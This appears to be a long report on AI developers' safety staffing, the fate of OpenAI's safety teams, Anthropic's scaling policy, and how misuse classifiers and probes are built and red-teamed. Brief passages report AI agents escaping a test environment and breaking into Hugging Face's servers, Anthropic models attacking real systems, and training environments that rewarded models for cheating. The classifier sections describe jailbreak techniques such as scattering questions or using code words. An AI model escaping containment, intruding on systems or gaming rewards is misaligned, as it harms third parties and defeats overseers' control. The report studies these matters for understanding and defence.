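In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) analysed openings for all kinds of jobs at the leading developers in early March 2026 for the research group Epoch AI. Research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. The share for sales and related jobs rose over the previous year from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Many of the new sales jobs were for technical staff who help customers put AI to use.

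The study's research category does not separate alignment from work on making models more capable. By a rough calculation, OpenAI had about 50 research openings of every kind, and only some of them would have been for alignment. Denain and Hutcheson counted 21 openings related to the company's own chips and put them at 3% of its listings, which implies about 700 listings. Research made up 7% of those.

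Low shares like these do not mean that the companies were shrinking their research. Denain and Hutcheson point out that advertisements show the jobs a company is trying to fill, and the mix of jobs among its existing staff may be quite different. One advertisement for a research engineer could lead to ten hires or to none. A company that already has a large research department and is expanding a small sales force will advertise mostly for salespeople.

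*Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a newsletter's count, put sales at about 40% of openings at both Anthropic and OpenAI, though this share depends on how roles are categorized. The count covers 708 roles at three developers. OpenAI alone seems to have advertised roughly that many in March 2026, so the count may also describe an earlier period. Anthropic had the most safety openings, and the newsletter highlighted those for machine-learning engineers on Anthropic's Safeguards team. OpenAI had an alignment team but was not publicly hiring for it.

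As that last finding shows, job advertisements can be a misleading measure of staff, because a team with no openings might have five members or a hundred. OpenAI has advertised alignment jobs at other times, so a count in one of those months would have given a different impression of its priorities.

### Safety's share of published research

Another way to estimate a company's effort is to look at what its researchers publish. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (starting in 2016), 86 from Anthropic's (starting in 2021) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index (starting in 2023). Finke gave each title to a Google language model, which estimated how likely the work was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. He counted a title as safety research if the model's estimate for safety was above 50%, then fitted a curve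 for each company to show how the safety share changed over time.

The share of publications about safety rose at OpenAI and seemed to rise slightly at DeepMind. It clearly fell at Anthropic, which Finke found surprising given the company's reputation. He suggested that the amount of safety work at Anthropic might not have changed, and that the people building products such as Claude Code had begun to publish more. The margins of error for the three companies overlapped or nearly did, so the study gives little basis for ranking them.

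Readers noticed that Finke's data left out Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, where the company publishes much of its safety research. If Anthropic moved more of its safety posts to that blog over time, the study would show a decline even if the company's researchers were writing just as many. Finke said he would need to add the blog in a second version.

DeepMind presents the opposite problem because it publishes a lot of work in other sciences that has little to do with its main language models. This work lowers safety's share of its papers but doesn't reflect how the company divides effort on those models. Finke also treated every item equally, so a short blog post counted as much as a paper that took a large team a year.

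The most damaging objection came from a reader, who argued that the important figure is safety's share of research on the most advanced language models, and that developers publish little of that research. They rarely reveal methods that make their best models more capable, because competitors could copy those methods, but many still publish useful safety work. Finke replied that he would have expected developers to publish at least their successful results after about six months. The reader thought this rarely happened.

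If the reader is right, published work makes safety look like a larger part of research than it is. Suppose a company has 90 people improving its models and 10 working on safety. If each group publishes 5 papers and the first keeps the rest of its work secret, safety makes up half of the papers but a tenth of the staff. Secrecy can also change from year to year, so a rising share of safety papers might only mean that the company has stopped publishing other work. Settling this would require internal records of who works on what, because a better sample of public papers would have the same bias.

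Even a perfect version of this study would not separate safeguards from alignment. A paper on classifiers that block questions about biological weapons and a paper on whether models hide their aims would both count as safety. The study would also miss most safeguards staff, because enforcement analysts and investigators seldom write research papers.

### Account bans and the safeguards workload

Measured by account bans, the workload of safeguards teams has grown even faster than Anthropic's workforce. The January edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reported 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. In July, Anthropic reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many.

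People cannot have examined all 11.4 million banned accounts one by one. At five minutes per ban and 900 working hours in six months, that would have required more than 1,000 analysts, and Anthropic had only about 5,300 employees in September. Automated systems must therefore have made most of the decisions, or analysts must have dealt with accounts in large batches. Once engineers have written a rule that recognises a fraudster's accounts, using it to ban thousands more takes little extra work.

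Many bans may have little to do with misuse, because Anthropic's total of banned accounts includes those that broke its terms of service or its policy on which countries it serves. A person who opens a new account after every ban can add to the total many times. The total can also rise because more people use Claude, or fall because better checks stop bad customers from signing up.

Commercial copying may account for part of the increase. Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking Anthropic's policies or terms. Based on the company's published revenue, that is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Some outside experts think much of it came from distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to an enormous number of questions. Anthropic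 has strong reasons to stop distillation, but banning companies that copy Claude is different work from stopping terrorists from using it.

The number of appeals is probably a better guide to how many staff are needed, because a customer who appeals a ban is asking for the decision to be reviewed. Appeals rose from 52,000 to 398,000. Reviewing 398,000 appeals at five minutes each would take about 37 full-time staff, though software may also handle some of them. Anthropic overturned about 3% of appealed bans in the second half of 2025 and about 11% in the first half of 2026. Its automated systems may have become less accurate as they banned more people, or a larger share of the customers with a good case may have appealed.

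Reports of child sexual abuse show the same mixture of automated and human work. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such cases. Of these, 12,614 came from software that compares uploaded files with known illegal images. Another 193 reports concerned matters such as grooming, trafficking or immediate danger to a child, and these may take much longer to prepare.

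Investigations of serious attackers are much harder to scale than account bans. A single investigation might take weeks and end with only a handful of banned accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies of operations that its Threat Intelligence team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance and fraud. The team had to work out what each group was doing, and it shared some of what it learned with the authorities and other companies.

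Alignment teams can also have more work than they can handle. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments, the tasks its models practise on, faster than it could check them. Some rewarded models for cheating, and a person had to judge each one that the automated monitors flagged. In April the company stopped changes to these environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems. It asked the people who had built the environments to test and repair them, so much of this work was done by employees who would not be included in a count of alignment researchers.

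## Where safety teams sit in the company and which ones last

A safety team can be large and still have little power inside the company. That power has at least three parts: surviving reorganisations, getting the money and computing resources the team needs, and being able to delay a release. A team whose work is tied to the product might be expected to do better on all three, because managers need that work to sell the product. OpenAI has reorganised its safety teams often enough to test this. Its teams with a role in releases have mostly outlasted the others, but their leaders have changed often, and it is much less clear that any of them could stop a launch that senior managers wanted.

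### OpenAI's safety teams in 2023 and 2024

OpenAI once had a trust and safety team that tried to keep the company's products from generating disinformation, hate speech and other harmful content. Its head, Dave Willner, stepped down in July 2023. *OpenAI Overhauls Content Moderation Efforts as Elections Loom* (Woo and Palazzolo, 2024) reports that the company spent months looking for a successor and then quietly stopped. *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023) describes the three groups that replaced the team. Safety Systems would work on deploying models safely, Preparedness would assess the dangers of new models, and Superalignment would study how to align AI systems that are more intelligent than people.

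Two of the three groups existed before the change, so the word "split" is a little misleading. OpenAI had announced Superalignment in July 2023 and, according to Daily Maverick (2024), launched Preparedness that October. Safety Systems was the closest successor to the old team, so the work of policing the product continued after that team ended.

Preparedness had the most formal role in releases. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* explains that the team scored each model for dangerous abilities once after training and again after developers had tried to reduce the risks. OpenAI promised not to release a model that scored too high.

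Superalignment had no such role, but OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to that amount. The team got a much smaller share in the company's quarterly budgets, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra processors between budgets.

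OpenAI had never specified how to calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant either 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. On that last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it dissolved the team after ten months.

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024. Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, had voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman the previous November and had not returned to work after Altman was reinstated. OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure, Leike resigned two days later, and the company told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was reassigning them. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

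Superalignment may have lost out on computing power because no product depended on the team, or because it lost its most influential supporter. Kahn's sources said that only Sutskever had enough influence to win arguments over computing power. Most of them said the shortage got worse after the attempt to remove Altman, but one said the team had been short from the start. If that source is right, even a co-founder's support was not enough to get the team the computing power OpenAI had promised.

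Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike by promising rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop". Kahn took this to mean much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make future models safe. That approach favours safety work that can be used in the next release. Within two weeks of dissolving Superalignment, OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and make recommendations to the board.

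AGI Readiness, another team without a direct role in releases, dissolved in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. It had advised on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for very capable AI. Some of its work went to the company's new chief economist, according to Fortune (2024). *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* reports that Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that other teams were doing some of both dissolved teams' research. Research on a topic can thus continue after its team dissolves, but the researchers may no longer have a manager whose main job is to argue for it.

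### The 2026 reorganisations

OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in early 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the team's purpose was to promote OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. A TechCrunch report quoted by Ftrain describes its work as communicating that mission to the public and to employees. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls the team the successor to Superalignment, but the two had little in common, so its closure is weak evidence about how OpenAI treats alignment research. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist" and told colleagues in July that he was leaving.

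In the same week in July, Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, told staff that he was leaving too. Zeff reported in Wired that a reorganisation put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems, reporting to Glaese. Chief research officer Mark Chen explained in a memo that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate.

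The reorganisation put Glaese, who was already OpenAI's head of alignment, in charge of the staff who build misuse safeguards. Judged by reporting lines alone, alignment would have gained standing, though news coverage presented the change as safety losing its independence to research.

In August, the Financial Times and OpenAI disagreed over whether the company had disbanded its Preparedness team. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had done so at the end of July and given the team's subjects, such as biology and cybersecurity, to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) withdrew the first version of its story and said that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. TNW pointed out that in both accounts different leaders are responsible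 for different dangers, so it is unclear whether a separate team still brings their findings together.

Preparedness had already had trouble keeping a leader. Rogelberg (2025), in *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary*, reports that in 2024 OpenAI reassigned an earlier head, Aleksander Madry, to work on AI reasoning. The company advertised the job in December 2025 at $555,000 a year plus shares, and hired Scandinaro from Anthropic in February. Despite the high pay, he left the post after about five months to work on AI systems that improve themselves.

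Leaders in other parts of OpenAI had no more job security. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* lists departures that summer by the chief revenue officer, a former chief operating officer and the chief executive's deputy, as well as the heads of safety and ethics. The chief revenue officer left after eight months, even though sales is closely tied to the product. The frequent changes of safety leaders therefore partly reflect turnover across the company.

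### The October dismissals

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and the firings became public on 1 October. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

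The researchers denied wrongdoing in an open letter. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote that Balesni, who worked with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

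OpenAI has not publicly specified what information it thinks the three researchers mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, because an employee could break a confidentiality rule while doing safety work in good faith. The three also warned that the company's communications about the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that they sent the letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two advisory groups. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the case matters for the standing of its safety staff, because researchers who work with an outside evaluator need to know what they may share and will probably share less if they think they could be fired for a mistake.

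### Which OpenAI teams lasted

The table sorts OpenAI's teams by whether their ordinary work was part of releasing or running a product.

| Team | Tied to releases? | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety | Yes | Replaced in 2023; other teams took over its work |
| Safety Systems | Yes | Still exists; under research since July 2026 |
| Preparedness | Yes | Still exists, according to OpenAI; broken up, according to the Financial Times |
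| Alignment | Partly | Still exists; its head took charge of all safety teams in July 2026 |
| Superalignment | No | Dissolved in May 2024, after 10 months |
| AGI Readiness | No | Dissolved in October 2024 |
| Mission Alignment | No | Disbanded by February 2026, after about 16 months |

OpenAI has dissolved all three teams that had no direct role in releases, while at least one of the three with such a role remains. This fits the claim that teams with a role in releases last longer, but seven teams at one company are a small sample, and two of the three dissolved teams lost their leaders at the same time. Some of the Alignment group's research goes into the models OpenAI sells, which may have helped the group last.

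There is less evidence on budgets. Superalignment's refused requests for computing power show that a team without a product can struggle to get it even after a public promise, but nobody has published a comparable account of what Safety Systems asked for and received. Anthropic moved staff to its safeguards work before launching Fable 5, so a launch can bring a team more people quickly.

The power to delay a release is the hardest part to observe. In early August 2026, OpenAI slowed its next model after finding that the model's hacking ability had reached what the company called a critical threshold. TNW notes that this was the kind of decision Preparedness was created to support, and that it came just after the team's reported break-up. OpenAI has not said who made the decision. The delay shows that dangerous test results can still slow a release there, but not whether a safety team could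 have insisted on a delay over senior managers' objections.

### Placing safety staff inside product and research teams

Chen argued that the July reorganisation would give safety staff an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Timing affects what a safety team can do. Suppose the team first sees a model two weeks before launch and finds that it helps people make nerve agents. The team can ask for a better classifier or a delay, and both will be unpopular. If its members had been working with the training team six months earlier, they might have kept the dangerous material out of the training data and avoided the need for a delay.

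Integration can also keep warnings from being ignored. TNW describes the danger that a central risk department's assessments get filed away because its members are not the people closest to the models. An analyst who sits beside the engineers can show them a failure and help fix it the same day.

The case for a separate team is strongest when the fix is expensive or the finding is embarrassing. An embedded analyst's manager may also be responsible for meeting the launch date, and may control the analyst's pay and next assignment. The manager could weaken a report without suppressing it, by asking for one more test or describing a danger as something to monitor after launch. According to The Next Web, critics say a team that reports to research has less leverage to delay or block a product than one that reports separately.

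OpenAI has also had disputes over publishing unwelcome findings. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, complained to Fortune (2024) about the lobbying staff's influence over what researchers could publish, and said that people focused on AGI safety were becoming "increasingly marginalized". Altman criticised Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind said in a June 2024 open letter that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns.

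But separation alone gives a team very little power. Superalignment was a separate team with famous leaders, and it could not get the processors it asked for, let alone stop a launch. A team also needs a rule that makes launches wait for its answer, and someone above the launch manager who will enforce that rule. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee could do this. The company said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until its safety concerns were addressed. That power belongs to board members, so safety staff still have to bring their findings to the committee and persuade it.

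A company can combine the two arrangements by placing the engineers who build classifiers inside product teams and having a smaller group, with its own manager and budget, judge whether the classifiers are good enough. This would slow the company somewhat, and the reviewers would need enough access to learn about problems in time.

### Trust and safety cuts at social media companies

Social media companies had a commercial reason to police their platforms long before AI developers did, because advertisers don't want their brands to appear beside abuse. They still cut safety jobs in 2022 and 2023, so a commercial reason doesn't guarantee that a safety team will last.

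Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and dismissed about half its employees the following week, saying the company was losing more than $4 million a day. Yoel Roth, who then ran trust and safety, said his department lost about 15% of its staff and that front-line moderators were the least affected. The first round of layoffs supports the claim that work tied to the product is less likely to be cut.

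Later cuts at Twitter went much deeper. In January 2024, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, published figures from the company showing that its trust and safety staff worldwide, including contractors, had fallen by 30% between the takeover and May 2023. The number of trust and safety engineers had fallen by 80%, from 279 to 55. Users notice quickly when moderators stop removing abuse, but detection software keeps running for a while after the engineers who built it leave, so the company saves their salaries at once and sees the damage later.

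Safeguards engineers at AI developers could be vulnerable to layoffs for the same reason, since a classifier also keeps working for a time after its builders leave. But jailbreaks spread quickly, and a new model may need new classifiers before it can go on sale, so a developer that cuts these engineers might notice the loss sooner than Twitter did.

Meta announced 11,000 job cuts in November 2022 and another 10,000 in March 2023. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said he had wrongly expected the pandemic's growth in online activity to last, and he called 2023 a "year of efficiency". CNBC reported in May 2023 that the cuts included more than 100 jobs related to trust, integrity and responsibility. That is a small share of the 21,000, though the count may be incomplete. The cuts show that Meta did not exempt safety staff when it wanted to save money, but they do not show that it singled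 them out.

Twitter is the stronger counterexample, because the commercial danger was real. Musk said in July 2023 that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. Advertisers were worried about Musk's own conduct as well as moderation, but he accepted a serious risk to sales when he cut the moderation staff. A commercial reason protects a team only while the people in charge believe it and care about the loss. A government order that halts sales, like the one against Fable 5, is harder to ignore than an advertiser's complaint.

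### Staff who leave and staff who adapt

Safety staff can also leave a team that the company still wants. Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, whose work on defending models against jailbreaks had commercial value. He resigned in February 2026 and published the letter he had sent to colleagues. He wrote that the world was in peril from AI, biological weapons and a series of connected crises. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, in himself, at Anthropic and in society, and that people at the company constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He wanted to write, study poetry and practise what he called courageous speech.

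Sharma also said he had achieved what he wanted at Anthropic and was proud of work that included defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. He did not say that the company had given his team too few resources, or name a decision that had made him leave. His letter is therefore poor evidence that safeguards researchers lack support, but better evidence that people whose work has commercial value can still resign over conflicts of conscience. The letter came two weeks before Anthropic gave up its main promise to pause, but he did not connect the two events.

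*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) helps to explain these pressures. Ali and colleagues interviewed technology company employees whose job was to bring ethical concerns into product development, and found three main obstacles: product launches took priority over ethical concerns, companies rewarded progress on numerical targets that ethics work rarely fitted, and frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships these employees relied on. With little formal backing, the employees had to persuade colleagues to support them, and they took a personal risk each time they raised a problem. The risk was greater for those from marginalised backgrounds.

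Misuse safeguards avoid the first obstacle when a launch depends on them. They avoid the second because their builders can report how many jailbreaks a classifier blocks and how many harmless requests it blocks by mistake. Much alignment research has no agreed measure of progress like this. The third obstacle affects both kinds of work. After each of OpenAI's reorganisations, staff would have had to work out again who could approve their requests and who would listen to a warning.

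Winning support also limits how employees can present their concerns. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) studied the employees whom technology companies make responsible for ethics and found that they had to work within the industry's existing beliefs, including its faith in technical fixes and in markets. An employee who wants to be heard learns to present a concern as a bug to repair or a risk to sales. This works well for a jailbreak but badly for the question of whether the company should build the model at all, because a technical fix can't settle that question and the commercial argument usually favors building. Both studies rely on interviews about ethics work in general, so their findings may not apply equally to specialists in catastrophic risk, whose employers often share their concerns, at least in public.

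### Who can stop a release at Anthropic

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company's experts draft a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for plans to develop or release models. The officer must also ensure that the work has enough resources. The policy gives neither the Safeguards team nor the Alignment team a veto, but their members influence the decision by supplying evidence and criticising drafts.

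The policy does not specify what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree. If both must approve, the officer can block a release, but the officer is an employee of a company the chief executive runs. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect a majority of the board, normally receive the decision after it is made. But they must approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger already posed by other developers.

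Anthropic employees who think the company has broken the policy can report it anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. It also promises that no agreement with current or former staff will stop them from raising safety concerns in public. By contrast, OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024 allowed the company to take back shares from people who criticised it after leaving. Altman said OpenAI had never done so and was changing the terms.

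A right to report violations is more useful when the policy contains firm rules, and in February 2026 Anthropic removed the most important one. Earlier versions of the policy had committed the company not to train or release models unless it had adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0 replaced this commitment with published safety goals, Risk Reports and industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. Semafor reported that an executive had told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

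Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will hold back a "highly capable" model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. A "highly capable" model is one that could replace Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. Neither promise applies if Anthropic is level with a careless competitor. In April, the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026).

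The new policy also treats misuse and misalignment differently. For the chemical and biological dangers behind ASL-3, Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its existing protections, including classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. For models that might be misaligned in high-stakes settings, it plans to report on their abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk, and to add systematic alignment assessments once models can automate research. A safeguards manager can therefore still cite a protection that the company says it will keep, while an alignment researcher can mostly cite a duty to assess and disclose.

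Outside reactions were mixed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks. GovAI became more positive after studying the new reports and safety goals, though it notes that these still depend largely on what Anthropic says about itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thinks the company has basically given up on hard barriers to releasing models, but he would rather it change the policy openly than quietly break the old promise.

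Anthropic could amend the old rule, and did so on 14 May 2025, eight days before first applying its ASL-3 protections. After the amendment, the security measures no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision and argued that so few employees could steal a model that the change barely affected the risk. Still, under the old rule, someone who wanted to delay a release could ask whether the model met the written standard. Now that person usually has to convince two executives that the danger outweighs the benefits, including any benefit of keeping up with competitors.

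Rohan Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests testing such authority by asking whether a company could afford to use it. He proposes that before finance chiefs approve a launch, they calculate the cost of a 90-day delay, including computing bills and promises to customers. For a model expected to bring in 5% of Anthropic's sales, that delay would lose about $830 million in revenue at the third-quarter rate. The Responsible Scaling Officer would have to defend that loss, usually without a rule requiring the delay.

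## Which tools built against misuse also help against misalignment

A tool that detects a customer's cyberattack may also detect one that a model starts on its own. In 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked three incidents in which Anthropic's own models attacked real systems. This is the clearest documented case of a misuse safeguard working against misalignment. For most other tools, developers have used similar methods on both problems or have only announced plans to. Even with a very good detector, developers would still need to learn how to train a model that behaves better.

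### How developers make a safety classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built its first classifiers of this kind. Anthropic started with written rules, called a constitution, that list content to block and similar content to allow. For chemical weapons, the classifier should block advice on buying restricted chemicals but allow explanations of high-school chemistry. Without the list of allowed content, it would block too many harmless chemistry questions.

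A language model that has not learned to refuse then turns the rules into training examples, because an ordinary model would decline to write the harmful ones. It writes questions in every category, with both harmful and harmless answers. Other software translates these, rewords them, puts them in the form of known jailbreaks and generates new attacks. Researchers also add harmless questions from contractors.

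Next, the researchers train a language model on the labelled examples. In the 2025 design, one classifier read the user's request and another read the answer as Claude wrote it. After every token, the answer classifier estimated whether the whole answer would be harmful, so the system could stop Claude partway through.

The classifier produces a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the system blocks the exchange. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues tried many thresholds and kept those that caught the most jailbreaks while staying within fixed limits on false alarms.

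Hired attackers then try to break the system. Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, and about 183 actively took part. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a subject. Many of the best attempts exploited the grading instead of the classifiers, since a long, padded answer could score points for mentioning the right technical terms without giving a criminal much help.

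Finally, developers fix the weaknesses the attackers find. They can rewrite the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifier, as Anthropic did after Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards.

### False alarms among millions of requests

Even a low false-alarm rate affects many people when nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose a service receives 10 million harmless requests a day and 100 from people who want help with weapons, and its classifier catches 95 of those 100. If it also flags 0.38% of the harmless requests, it blocks 38,000 of them a day, and only about one flag in 400 is correct. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, it blocks 5,000, and about one flag in 54 is correct.

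Checking every flag by hand, at five minutes each, would take about 400 people working eight-hour days at the higher rate and about 53 at the lower one. The classifier catches the same 95 attackers at either rate, but the lower rate means 33,000 fewer unnecessary refusals a day, which is why developers work so hard to lower it by even a fraction of a percent.

### Anthropic's classifiers in 2025 and 2026

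Anthropic's hired attackers found no universal jailbreak for the prototype, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's consumer service, so Anthropic could not have sold it. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, with a longer list of allowed content and smaller classifiers. They tested it on artificial jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons. Of these attempts, 86% succeeded against Claude when it had only its own training to protect it, and 4.4% succeeded when the classifiers were added.

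The classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and its refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The refusal figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so the increase is about 19 refusals, which is too few to rule out chance.

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of Claude with these defences. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that nobody got answers to all eight forbidden questions in the first five days, but four participants did after that, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The demonstration was easier to beat than a real service because an automatic grader told participants when they had succeeded, and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week.

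Further testing revealed two weaknesses in the 2025 design. Attackers could scatter a harmful question through harmless text for the model to reassemble, or have the model answer in code words. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the question. Testers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. But the new classifier cost about 50% more to run.

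The researchers then added a probe as a first stage that needs little computation. It checks every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to the classifier, and the final score combines the results of both. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% in computation.

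Anthropic also says that refusals fell by 87% from the original system, which matches the published rates of 0.38% and 0.05%. But most of that improvement seems to have come before the new design. When Cunningham and colleagues measured a later version of the 2025 design for comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic. The new design's clearest advantage is that it used only 3.5% as much compute as the older system.

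The evidence that the final system resists attacks better than the older one is less certain. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found one serious vulnerability in roughly 198,000 attempts. At the older system's rate, they would have found between three and four on average. But if each attempt had the same small chance of success, they would find one or none about 12% of the time even at that rate.

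### How a probe cuts the cost

While a language model works out what to write next, it turns each token into long lists of numbers called activations. It normally uses these once and discards them. A probe reuses them to calculate a score:

score = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, sums the results and adds b. The function σ converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Researchers run conversations labeled harmful or harmless through the model and adjust w and b until the scores match the labels.

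Running a probe takes very little computation because it reads internal values the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, would need about 8 billion operations, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

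Training a probe to monitor a conversation as it happens raises a further problem, because each training label describes a whole conversation. A conversation about weapons may open with ten harmless messages, and simple training would teach the probe to treat them as suspicious. The researchers therefore average the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time and concentrate the training on the passages it scores as most likely to be harmful.

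The computation saved depends on how many requests the probe passes on. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate the total as the computation for the first stage plus f times the computation for the second, where f is the share of harmless requests that reach the second stage. Their illustrative figures are 0.1% of the main model's computation for a probe and 25% for a large classifier. With the 5.5% from the 2026 trial as f, the total would be 0.1% + 0.055 × 25%, or about 1.5%, compared with 25% for running the large classifier on every request.

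### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has developed probes to catch people who ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares many probe designs with language models doing the same job. The preferred probe missed 8.6% of plainly worded attacks, the same share as Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When the probe handled the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to Flash, the two together made fewer errors than Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much, though the margins of error were wide. Google has since added misuse probes based on these findings to the public version of Gemini.

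Long inputs caused the most trouble. A simple probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks in long prompts, because one harmful request barely changes the average when the prompt also contains several entire codebases. The preferred probe instead uses the score of the most suspicious short stretch of text, and it missed 3%. Another option was to train an existing design on long prompts, but this made training 22 times as expensive.

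When another model disguised the attacks as stories, the preferred probe still missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

The table gives the main results for the three systems. The two companies measured different things, so their figures can't be used to rank them. Google DeepMind counted an attack as missed if the probe didn't flag the prompt, even though Gemini might still have refused to answer it.

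| System | Successful or missed attacks | Harmless requests refused or flagged | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 classifiers | 4.4% of artificial jailbreaks, down from 86% | 0.38 percentage points more refusals | 23.7% extra |
| Anthropic's 2026 system | 1 serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts | 0.05% of traffic | About 1% extra |
| Google DeepMind's preferred probe | 2.4% of known jailbreaks; 42% of attacks rewritten as stories | 0.7% of ordinary coding requests; 6.7% of harmless security questions | Under 1/10,000 of a language-model classifier |

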